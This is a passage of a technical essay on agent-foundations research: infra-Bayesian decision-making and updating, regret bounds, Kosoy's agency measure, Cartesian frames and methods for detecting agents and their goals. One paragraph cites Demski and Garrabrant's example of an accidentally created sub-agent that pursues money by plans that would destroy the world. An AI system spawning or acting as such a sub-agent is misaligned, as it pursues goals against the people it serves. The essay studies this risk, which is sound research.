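$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in H}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}[U]$$

For example, suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It can choose a ticket that pays 10 coins on heads, a ticket that pays 10 coins on tails, or a fixed payment of 4.5 coins. It can also toss its own fair coin to decide which ticket to take.

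| Choice | Expected coins if heads has chance 0.4 | If 0.5 | If 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Tails ticket | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed payment | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Random ticket | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes a random ticket, but if it has to name one ticket, it prefers the fixed payment to either of them. No single probability of heads explains that preference, because turning down the heads ticket for 4.5 coins requires a chance of heads below 0.45, turning down the tails ticket requires a chance of tails below 0.45, and the two chances must add up to 1. A single rule and a single set of distributions produce all of these choices, but an observer who expected every agent to have one probability for each event might conclude that two agents with different beliefs were taking turns. A test for unity in behaviour therefore needs to allow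 for beliefs that consist of a set of distributions.

The agent can also have several hypotheses of this type and give them prior weights. It then finds the worst-case value under each hypothesis and averages these values by weight. If it gives equal weight to a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 and a chance between 0.7 and 0.9, the heads ticket is worth 5.5 coins, the average of the worst-case values 4 and 7.

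Regret changes to match. Let $V$ be the most that an agent could guarantee itself per round if it knew the true hypothesis but not which distribution in it will apply. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=T\,V-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

If an agent's only hypothesis is that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, an agent that takes random tickets earns 5 coins per toss and has no regret, even though the heads ticket would have earned 6. The standard gets stricter when the agent has sharper hypotheses. If its class also includes the range from 0.58 to 0.62, that hypothesis is true too, and an agent with vanishing regret per toss must eventually earn at least 5.8 coins per toss. The guarantee covers any regularity the agent can express, however complicated the rest of the world is.

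### Updating without abandoning a plan

Updating a set of distributions by applying Bayes's rule to each member can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent draws one ball without looking. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 9 coins. Otherwise, the agent is told that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, winning 9 coins if the bet is right.

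Before the draw, a plan to bet on red wins with a red or yellow ball. There may be no yellow balls, so the plan guarantees only 3 coins on average. A plan to bet on black wins with any of the 60 black or yellow balls, so it is worth exactly 6 coins on average. The agent therefore plans to bet on black. Then it hears that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each distribution separately, betting on black is now worth nothing in the worst case, where the urn has no black balls. Betting on red is still worth at least 3 coins on average, so the agent switches to red, even though its original plan already took this news into account.

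Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the switch by keeping a record of what each distribution would have paid in the case that did not happen.

| Black balls in the urn | Expected coins from the yellow case | Total if the agent bets on red | Total if it bets on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 60 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The worst case is still 3 coins for red and 6 for black, so the agent keeps to its plan.

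Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general rule. Each element of the agent's belief is a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale factor $\lambda$ and a fixed offset $b$, and it values a payoff $g$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, it makes the change

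$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\longrightarrow\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

Here $L$ equals 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. The first part keeps only the futures that fit the observation, and the second adds the expected payoff of the futures that don't fit to the offset. A final rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

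The agent's beliefs now depend on its goals. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the same agent would have planned to bet on red, and would still bet on red after hearing the same news. A Bayesian agent can store its beliefs separately from its utility function. We might not find a separate store of beliefs inside an infra-Bayesian agent, but that would not make the agent less unified.

### A predictor as a hypothesis

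Standard environments respond to an agent's actions, but some respond to its policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box that contains one coin. A predictor has already put ten coins in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe a perfect predictor using two ordinary environments that don't depend on the agent's policy. The closed box is full in one and empty in the other. The hypothesis also treats any history that contradicts the prediction as infinitely good, so such a history is never the worst case. If the agent takes only the closed box, the "empty" environment contradicts the prediction, and the worst case is 10 coins. If it takes both boxes, the "full" environment contradicts the prediction, and the worst case is 1 coin. The agent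 therefore takes only the closed box, which has the better worst case.

Critics have objected that the infinite reward is artificial and that the method returns only the answer built into it. Kosoy replied that the infinite reward is unnecessary, because the hypothesis can assign zero probability to contradictory histories. She considers learning the important test. Standard reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, although they do reach it in the original Newcomb problem. Infra-Bayesian agents provably reach the best reward, as long as the predictor's behaviour does not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

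That condition matters when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if the agent would leave the first behind on seeing the second full. An agent that would take both never sees the second box full, so its behaviour in that case is never tested. Kosoy leans towards not expecting any learner to succeed here. A learner that observes something a hypothesis rules out has to drop the hypothesis, so it can't also keep to a plan made for that observation.

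### Regret bounds and running times

An agent that maximises its worst case still has to learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy (2024) analysed this in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for a bandit problem in which each arm has an unknown credal set instead of a fixed payout rate. In every round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary who sees the choice then picks any distribution from that arm's set, so tossing a private coin no longer protects the agent as it did in the ticket example. Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$ for hypothesis classes that resemble linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of the arm. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the regret bounds to a wider range of problems, including Markov decision processes with few states. Neither work showed that the learner could run in a reasonable time.

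Kosoy and Pathak proved this for one special case. Each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, in any number of dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a list of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose any distribution whose average satisfies them. For example, a shopkeeper who orders crates of apples might know that the red and green crates delivered will add up to the number ordered, but the supplier decides the split. If a red crate is worth 3 coins and a green one 1, the shopkeeper is guaranteed only 1 coin per crate. If the shopkeeper also learns that there are always twice as many red crates as green, which is a second equation, the guarantee rises to about 2.3 coins per crate.

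The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the average outcomes it considers possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about $\log T$ enlargements. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but options the adversary never uses do no harm. Because the ellipsoid starts small, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though it expects the worst within that hypothesis.

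A simple version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds has regret of about $T^{2/3}$. A better version stops playing an arm as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, which lowers the regret to about $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors. The running time is polynomial in $T$ and the size of the problem's description. The theorem also needs a condition that prevents the set of solutions to the equations from touching the ball of outcomes only at its edge.

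Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or letting the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case in which that step is easy but learning is still hard. The result is a long way from an efficient general agent. It is also very new, and language models drafted the detailed proofs from the researchers' notes, so it is worth checking independently.

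### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. Their program stores a finite list of weighted distributions with offsets. These are only the corners of the full set, because the worst case is always at a corner. At each step, the program scores a list of candidate policies by their worst case, follows the best one and updates its belief. When that belief contains only one element, the program makes exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

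In one test, the first of two slot machines has a 0.3 to 0.7 chance of paying, and the second has a 0.4 to 0.8 chance. An unknown mechanism can change these chances at every step. The program always plays the second machine, whose chance of paying never falls below 0.4. It does better in the worst case than Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, so the comparison is weak.

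The program also solved Newcomb's problem with imperfect predictors, switching from both boxes to only the closed one once the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%. At 90% accuracy, taking only the closed box earns 9 coins on average, and taking both earns 2. The program was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this test involved no learning.

A third experiment did involve learning. The agent doesn't know which of two machines pays on 70% of pulls and which pays on 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worst case.

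| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian that knows how dangerous the worlds are, and much better than one that is badly wrong about the danger. But this comes with high regret in safe worlds. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls. If so, a regret of 39.6 means the agent played the worse machine 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly, and that the program handles only small problems in which actions have no lasting effects. Even the risky machine is not a trap in the sense of the previous section, because the agent can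 stop playing it after a loss.

### Is the theory too cautious, or too thin?

In 2023 a mathematician who had studied infra-Bayesianism for more than three months with Kosoy as his mentor published a mostly critical assessment. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few useful properties that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. He also found that the theory did nothing about traps or the vast amounts of data a general agent would need. He doubted that real minds come close enough to any ideal for the mathematics to matter, and asked whether a better theory of optimal agents would have helped British generals predict Napoleon. He added that the lack of results was not surprising, because only two people had worked on the theory for a few years.

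The regret bounds described above have since answered part of the first complaint, though mostly for bandits. The point about traps still stands, because an infra-Bayesian agent in front of the red and green doors knows no more about what lies behind them than a Bayesian does. The Napoleon comparison seems to me somewhat unfair, because Kosoy defends the theory less as a way to predict individuals than as a way to prove things about designs. The comparison does show how far the theory is from describing any existing agent.

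The same critic argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* that worst-case reasoning can have repugnant results. Suppose an agent thinks that a second identical instance of suffering adds little to the badness of the first. Because it reasons from the worst case, it also assumes, unless it knows otherwise, that unobserved parts of the universe already contain every kind of suffering many times over. It would then agree to torture someone so that a child could have ice cream, because it assumes that such torture already exists elsewhere but doesn't assume the same of the child's enjoyment. In general, it would act as if nothing had negative value.

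A reply to the post points out that this requires the agent's hypotheses to allow anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, makes that assumption, but infra-Bayesianism in general does not. Another reply answers the broader charge of excessive pessimism by arguing that an agent soon sees that many things are not as bad as they could be, such as a chair that isn't broken, and learns that some law limits the worst case. This is a good answer when observing carries little risk. But in the slot machine experiment, the agent could find out that a machine was safe only by risking a catastrophe, so it hardly ever tried.

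A third commenter objected that pessimism leads to bad choices in situations that are already worse than chance would produce. Random interference usually damages a city, but it would improve a minefield, or the score of a student who gets every multiple-choice question wrong. The commenter suggested treating disorder, rather than the lowest possible utility, as the worst case. Nobody in the discussion worked out whether the theorems would still hold with this change.

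### Agents that learn about computations

An agent can be much smaller than its world and still have the right theory of it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Its uncertainty would then be about the results of computations. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

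*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes metacognitive agents to fill this gap. Besides acting in and observing the outside world, such an agent has an internal interface through which it can run any program and see the output. It has a prior over what programs will output and learns from the ones it runs, much as it would learn about slot machines by pulling their levers. It can also connect its beliefs about programs to its beliefs about the world. "The world behaves like program $q$" is a short hypothesis even if $q$ would take a billion years to run. The agent can hold this hypothesis, run faster programs that reveal something about $q$, and act on what it finds.

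This moves the nonrealizability from the agent's beliefs about the world to its beliefs about programs. If the world is computable, the agent can have an exact description of it and be uncertain only about computations. No computable hypothesis can give the right output for every program, so the agent's beliefs about programs never fully match the truth. Kosoy therefore suggests using infra-Bayesian hypotheses about programs, such as "this program always outputs an even number", which can be true and useful without specifying the number.

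The arrangement might also help with traps. Running a program rarely does lasting harm, so the agent can experiment freely with programs. If it survives long enough, it could learn most of the relevant facts about computations and use them to plan in a dangerous outside world nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal agent. It could also use this knowledge to improve its own learning algorithm.

A related theory, Garrabrant's logical induction, describes how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs. Kosoy argues that it leaves out much of what an agent needs. It concerns only beliefs, while she wants guarantees about achieving goals. Its guarantees apply only in the limit, without useful rates of convergence. The reasoner also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.

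One possible starting point is the theory of how to learn automata, which are simple machines with a finite number of states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a number of questions polynomial in its size if it can ask two kinds of question: what the automaton does with a given input, and whether a complete description of it is correct, with a counterexample supplied if not. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind by running the program. It can approximate the second by making predictions from its current description until one fails. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to good planning, and automata are much simpler than programs in general.

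An agent that can run any program can also run one that is itself an agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn that searching a rich enough space of programs may turn up such sub-agents by accident, with goals that differ from the original agent's. In their example, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that would make money by destroying the world.

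## How can one tell from behaviour whether a system is an agent, and how many agents it is?

Detecting a sub-agent that has arisen by accident requires a test that separates agents from everything else. Maximising some utility function can't be that test because, as noted earlier, every policy maximises a utility function that simply rewards following it. A stone in a field maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it lies still and 0 to every other history. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that with such a utility function the policy is Bayes-optimal for every prior, so knowing what the system believes doesn't help.

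Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one cannot tell what a system wants from its behaviour alone. They explain a policy by a goal and a planner, a rule that turns goals into policies. For example, a trader who grows rich might want money and be good at getting it, want to be poor but always choose the worst trades for that goal, or follow a fixed routine that has nothing to do with any goal. All three explanations predict the same trades.

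Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible explanation. Suppose the shortest description of the trader's policy takes 1,000 bits. Any explanation that predicts all her trades contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The contrived explanation "she follows this policy, and following it is her goal" is only slightly longer than that, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

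Kosoy disagrees with their conclusion. Her answer is easier to follow after an earlier attempt to measure agency, whose faults it tries to repair.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy by how much reward it earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,\mathrm{EU}^{\pi}_{q}$$

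Here $q$ ranges over the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The score is the policy's expected utility under AIXI's prior, so AIXI has the highest score by definition. The formula lets us ask how close any other policy comes to that maximum.

The score depends heavily on the programming language. Suppose a "still world" gives full reward as long as the agent does nothing, and no reward ever again once it moves. An ordinary language can be changed so that the computer runs the still world whenever a program's first seven digits include a 1. If all seven are zeros, the computer runs the remaining digits as an ordinary program.

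The still world now has a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128, or 127/128. A policy that never moves scores at least 0.992, and a policy that moves on the first step scores at most 0.008. AIXI built on this language would never move.

Yet the change to the language makes every other program only seven bits longer. Seven bits hardly matter when we measure the length of something's shortest description, so such lengths are useful even though they depend on the language. The Legg-Hutter measure is not similarly robust to small changes in the language, and Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is entirely subjective.

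The measure also takes the reward as given, so it can't be used to find out what a system is aiming at. A doctor who spends her savings on treating the poor may be pursuing her goal with great skill, but she gets a low score if the reward is how much money she has.

### Kosoy's agency measure

Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, searches over both choices, the goal and the language, and charges for each in bits. For a policy $\pi$ it is

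$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\zeta_M}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\zeta_M}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right)$$

$U$ is a computable utility function and $M$ is a programming language, which determines a Solomonoff prior $\zeta_M$. $K$ stands for the length of the shortest description in some fixed reference language. (The symbol sup means the maximum, or the limit if no single choice reaches it.)

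For a given utility function $U$ and prior $M$, we first find the length of the shortest policy that would earn at least as much as $\pi$, as judged by $U$ and $M$. This length measures how hard it is to do that well. We then subtract the number of bits needed to describe $U$ and $M$. The measure is the highest result over all choices of $U$ and $M$, so it corresponds to the best available interpretation of $\pi$ as pursuing a goal.

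Suppose the trader's policy now takes 1,200 bits to describe, including 200 bits of habits that earn her nothing. The lengths in this table are made up.

| Policy and the goal we ascribe to it | Shortest policy that does as well | Goal and prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, to lie still | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 |
| Long list of random moves, to make exactly those moves | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
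| Trader, to become poor | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| Trader, to become rich | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The interpretation that the trader wants to be poor fails because giving everything away on the first day would achieve that better and takes very few bits to describe. The contrived utility function for the random moves fails because it has to contain the whole list of moves. Rigging the language similarly fails because a language that makes a complicated policy look optimal by penalizing every departure from it has to contain a description of that policy.

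Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity considers the length of the whole explanation, which the contrived reading keeps short. Kosoy avoids this argument by counting only the complexity of the goal and the prior, and by giving credit for performance that is hard to match. She also assumes that the planner isn't systematically bad at pursuing its goal, which is a problem when the measure is applied to humans. If a smoker wants to quit and keeps failing, the measure may assign him the goal of smoking.

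### What is known about the measure

Kosoy lists four properties that she describes as easy to check:

- AIXI's policy has an infinite score, because no computable policy does as well.
- A computable policy scores at most about as many bits as it takes to describe. The policy always does at least as well as itself, so the shortest policy that matches it is no longer than its own description.
- There are computable policies with scores as high as one likes, and for some of them nearly every bit of the description counts towards the score.
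- Changing the reference language changes the score by at most a fixed amount, which does not depend on the policy.

Because of the second property, she reads the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. For the trader, that would be 950 of 1,200. The Legg-Hutter measure lacks the last property. That property still allows the score to shift by, say, 50 bits, so we can't tell whether a system with a score of 10 is an agent, but we can be quite sure that one with a score of 10,000 is.

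Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she knew little else about how the measure behaves. She conjectures that chance rarely produces agency. A program that fills in a huge table of moves by tossing coins creates policies with enormously long descriptions, but she conjectures that their average score is no higher than about the length of the program. Other open problems are about which scores can occur. For example, a machine with $n$ internal states takes on the order of $n\log n$ bits to describe, so its score can't be much higher than that, but it is unclear how close such machines can get.

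She also considered two variants that use the chance that a randomly written policy does equally well, instead of the shortest equally good policy. For instance, if one random policy in 1,024 matches the trader, the trader's performance counts as ten bits. It is also an open problem whether these variants differ from the original by at most a fixed amount.

A commenter on the agenda raised a more serious difficulty, which is that some very capable policies have short descriptions. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game needs only the rules, the goal and a few lines of search code. The goal already contains the rules, so the program's description is only slightly longer than the goal's, and the perfect player hardly counts as an agent. The commenter made the point more generally with approximations to AIXI, whose computing limit can be astronomically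 large and still take only a few bits to write down, because some very large numbers have short formulas.

Kosoy was already aware of this and agreed that it was important. She expects the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model. In that version, a policy gets a high score only if no short program can match it, however long the program runs, which is a strange requirement for an agent. A realistic version would penalize the use of computation.

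Kosoy had earlier sketched a version with computational limits, which adds up five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to prepare the policy, and the time and memory needed to use it. Preparing the policy resembles training, and using it resembles running the trained system. The sum uses the logarithm of time, so trying a million passwords adds about as much to the total as storing one 20-bit password. The perfect chess player would then get a high score, because matching it would take a long program or a lot of time or memory. This version still needs a good theory of simple and efficient hypotheses, which Kosoy counts among the agenda's unsolved problems.

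### Inferring the goal

The measure also suggests how to infer what an agent wants. If we assume for simplicity that we know the agent's prior, we can search for the utility functions that give the highest difference, or close to it, and treat them as candidates for the agent's goal. This excludes the contrived function because its difference is about zero.

This is useful only if the candidate utility functions agree with each other. There is no reason to expect that for a stone, which has no natural utility function. Kosoy hopes they agree when the score is very high. For the extreme case, in which a policy is exactly AIXI for some computable utility function, Kosoy conjectured that any two such functions must be "locally equivalent". This means that for every possible infinite history, one function equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant on all histories that share a long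 enough beginning with it. Such a change of scale doesn't affect an agent's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the temperature.

The conjecture is false as stated, and the agenda now includes a note to that effect. If an agent never presses a certain red button, we can change its utility function so that every history in which it presses the button is worth zero. This gives the agent no new reason to press the button, so its policy is still optimal, but the two utility functions can differ in any way on those histories.

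Kosoy suggested several repairs: letting the utility function depend only on observations, restricting the comparison to histories that the policy actually leads to, or requiring the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take. The first repair also fails in general. Suppose a lamp shines green or red, and the utility depends on the number $k$ of green flashes before the first red one. Under a reasonable prior, always pressing the button that tends to keep the lamp green is optimal for both $1-2^{-k}$ and $1-3^{-k}$. The first function's shortfall from 1 is about 8 times the second's after five green flashes, and about 58 times after ten. This ratio grows without bound, so no change of scale turns one function into the other.

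However, the policy in the counterexample, "always press this button", is very simple and has a score near zero. The repaired conjecture may still be true for strongly agentic policies.

Even a true conjecture of this type would have limited use. Kosoy wants to build a system that infers another agent's goals from its policy and pursues them better than that agent does. She notes that we can presumably infer the goals exactly only when the agent's score is infinite, and such an agent cannot be improved on. With a finite score, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more skilfully. She therefore thinks the new system needs an extra advantage, such as faster hardware.

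### Two people and one heater

ADAM gives a number for one policy, but that number doesn't show whether the policy belongs to one agent or several. Kosoy has considered the objection that a human may consist of several agents. She prefers to start with a single-agent model and abandon it only when it is well understood and clearly inadequate. She compares this to speaking of the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

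Imagine a house so well insulated that it keeps its temperature until someone changes it. Ana wants the house at 18 degrees every day, and Ben wants it at 22. Ana controls the temperature on odd days and Ben on even days. On her days, Ana opens the windows until the house cools to 18 degrees. Ben then burns one coin's worth of fuel per degree to bring it back to 22. The house next door has a single caretaker who gives equal weight to both temperatures every day.

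Let each person's discomfort be the square of the distance from the temperature they want. Ana's discomfort is 0 on her own days and 16 on Ben's, so it averages 8, as does Ben's. The caretaker minimises the sum of the two discomforts by keeping the house at 20 degrees, where Ana and Ben would each have a discomfort of 4. If both houses start at 20 degrees, the caretaker never burns any fuel, while Ben burns 200 coins' worth in 100 days. Ana and Ben would therefore both be better off under the caretaker's policy than taking turns.

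The agency measure does not show that the first house has two controllers, because a single utility function fits their behaviour perfectly: "be close to 18 degrees on odd days and close to 22 on even days". If the dial has 32 settings, each temperature takes five bits, so the function needs ten bits plus a few for the rule about days. The caretaker's function needs the same ten bits plus a few for the instruction to add the two discomforts. In general, a description of two goals and a rule for taking turns is only slightly longer than a description of the two goals alone. A penalty for length removes contrived utility functions, but it has little effect on this sort of combination.

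Ana also undoes Ben's work every other day, which is a more telling difference. He pays to raise the temperature by four degrees, and the next morning she opens the window and lets the heat out. An agent that valued both temperatures would not behave like this. Undoing is still only a clue, since a single baker also heats an oven every morning and lets it cool every night. To find out whether the controllers want the changes, we could offer whoever is in charge a free lock that holds the present temperature for a month.

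| Who controls the heater | Temperatures | Fuel over 100 days | Response to the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben in turn | 18, 22, 18, 22, … | 200 coins | Each accepts it on their own day |
| One agent that wants 18 on odd days and 22 on even days | 18, 22, 18, 22, … | 200 coins | Refuses it every day |
| One agent that weighs both temperatures equally every day | 20 throughout | None | Doesn't mind either way |

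An observer who has watched only a hundred ordinary days can't tell the first two rows apart, because their behaviour differs only once someone offers the lock. Ana and Ben together still have a different policy from the agent in the second row, since a policy specifies what a system would do after every history, including histories that never happen.

A single-agent description could still fit all the behaviour if it were a few bits longer, with an added clause that values a lock according to the day it was offered. The case for two agents then rests on a judgement that people normally care about how warm a house is and not about the date they got a lock. Two agents can also be mistaken for one agent with incomplete preferences. If Ana and Ben could each veto any change, they would leave the house at whatever temperature between 18 and 22 degrees they found it, so neither would ever undo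 the other's work.

### Drawing the boundary with Cartesian frames

So far we have assumed that we know where one controller ends and another begins. The dualistic model takes that boundary for granted, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent consists of parts that can change and work at cross purposes. *Defining agents* sets out the missing piece as a research problem, which is to find a formal criterion that says whether a system contains an agent and where in the system it is. (A related question, the agent structure problem, is whether acting like an agent requires having the internal parts of one.)

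Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 to describe many possible boundaries between agent and environment in the same world. We can picture a frame as a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is an option for the environment, and each cell contains the possible world that results from that pair.

Let $X$ be Ana's possible settings for Monday, $Y$ Ben's for Tuesday, and $Z$ everything else, such as the weather. Writing the agent's options first and the environment's second, we can draw the boundary around Ana or around the whole household:

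$$\text{Ana}=(X,\;Y\times Z)\qquad\qquad\text{household}=(X\times Y,\;Z)$$

Both frames describe the same worlds, but Ben is part of Ana's environment in the first and part of the agent in the second. Garrabrant calls Ana a multiplicative subagent of the household, because each of the household's options combines one of hers with one of Ben's. With 32 settings on the dial, the household has 1,024 options for the two days and can make sure the house is at 20 degrees on both. Ana has 32 options and can make sure of this only on Monday.

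An additive subagent is the same agent with fewer options, for example after making a promise. If the dial runs from 1 to 32 degrees and the household resolves never to set it above 21, the household keeps 441 of its 1,024 options and faces the same environment as before. Garrabrant also defines subagents in general and proves that every one arises from an additive step followed by a multiplicative one. The larger agent first gives up some options, then divides what is left among its parts.

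This part of the theory is ordinary mathematics, but a frame contains only options, with no beliefs, goals or probabilities. Tuesday's dial is a subagent of the household whether Ben, a timer or the wind turns it. Cartesian frames can therefore describe the household as having two parts, but they give no reason to prefer that description to one with a single agent, or to think that either part wants anything.

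### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, brings goals into the definition of an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone rewires Ben's heater so that turning the dial up makes the house colder, Ben will learn to turn it down to warm the house. A stone rolling down a hill would take the same path even if reaching the bottom had worse consequences.

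Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal diagram with a second variable for its mechanism, the rule that produces it. In the heater example, the ordinary variables include the two settings and each person's comfort. The mechanisms are the rules by which Ana and Ben choose settings and the rules that determine how comfortable each of them is at a given temperature. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether a second responds, while holding all the others fixed.

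If Ana gets a thick jumper and is now most comfortable at 16 degrees, her rule for odd days changes. Ben's rule for even days stays the same, as long as the experimenter keeps Ana's rule fixed while checking his. A change in Ben's preferred temperature affects only the rule for even days. This gives two separate groups, each with its own decision and goal, and the method counts each group as an agent. In the caretaker's house, a change in either taste alters the settings on every day, so there is only one group. If an automatic timer switches between 18 and 22 degrees, neither change has any effect and there is no agent, even though the temperatures are the same ones Ana and Ben originally chose.

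The method also has to separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Ben may care about the price of fuel only because he is saving for a holiday. The experimenter can test this by cutting the link between the price of fuel and Ben's savings. If Ben's rule then stops responding to the price, he cared about it only as a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, their procedure recovers the right diagram and labels the decisions and goals correctly. The experimenter must have chosen suitable variables and be able to change each mechanism separately, and the agents must respond optimally. Their definition of an agent is a proposal, which no theorem could establish.

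Critics have asked how to apply the test to a physical system that doesn't come divided into variables and mechanisms. For instance, it is unclear whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The result also depends on when a change happens. If Ana's taste had changed before someone built the timer for her, the builder would have chosen different settings, so the timer and its builder together would pass as an agent.

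This way of counting also groups agents by their goals and provides little information about their internal structure. Two strangers who take turns with the dial and both aim only at Ana's comfort would count as a single group because their behaviour could be unified without a unified structure behind it, even though they share no beliefs and have never met.

### Kosoy's proposed agent detector

Both of these methods need someone to supply the candidate parts or variables. Kosoy hopes to do without this. She asks whether a person's observations and actions should be taken as the light on the retina and the movements of muscles, the electrical signals at the surface of the brain, or those at the edge of the cortex. It is also unclear whether a person's inner monologue counts as input and output. Even with the right boundary, watching someone doesn't show their whole policy, because a policy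 includes what they would have done in other situations.

Her proposal starts from infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends infra-Bayesianism from an agent's own point of view to the physical world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe hypotheses that jointly cover the physical state of the world and the results of computations. They then define the bridge transform, an operation that determines from such a hypothesis which computations the physical universe carries out.

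Roughly, a universe runs a program if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. A calculator that shows 56 after someone enters 7 × 8 passes this test, because it would have shown a different number if the product had been different. A stone fails, even if someone labels its molecules so that they spell out 56, because the molecules would have been in the same places whatever 7 × 8 was.

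The bridge transform would list the running programs, and the agency measure would pick out the ones that behave as agents. Combining them should give what Kosoy calls an agent detector, a mathematical operation that takes any hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. Since a program determines an output for every input, the detector would also cover choices the agent never had to make. Kosoy speculates that a version of the measure for metacognitive agents would treat some of a person's inner life as input and output through the internal interface. She also suspects a formal link with Cartesian frames but hasn't worked it out.

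The proposal's bridge transform is defined, and Kosoy and Appel have published proofs about it. The agency measure is also defined and has four simple properties, but the detector that joins the two is an informal plan. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also forces an agent to act as if nothing had negative value, which is the problem behind the torture example in the previous section. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now notes that a seemingly satisfactory solution exists.

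It is unclear what the detector would return for the house with the heater. The universe runs Ana's program and Ben's program, so it also runs a combined program in which the two take turns. If Ana and Ben each score high enough to count as agents, the combined program may too, since its goal has a short description and matching its performance takes roughly the skill of both. The detector could then list three agents in a house with two people. Kosoy's plan needs a threshold for the agency score, and she warns that setting it wrongly could make the detector pick out the wrong creature in a room. But the threshold only decides which programs count as agents. Deciding whether the household is a third agent, or just Ana and Ben counted again, would take a further rule about agents that contain other agents.

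## When do preferences fit one agent, and when only a committee?

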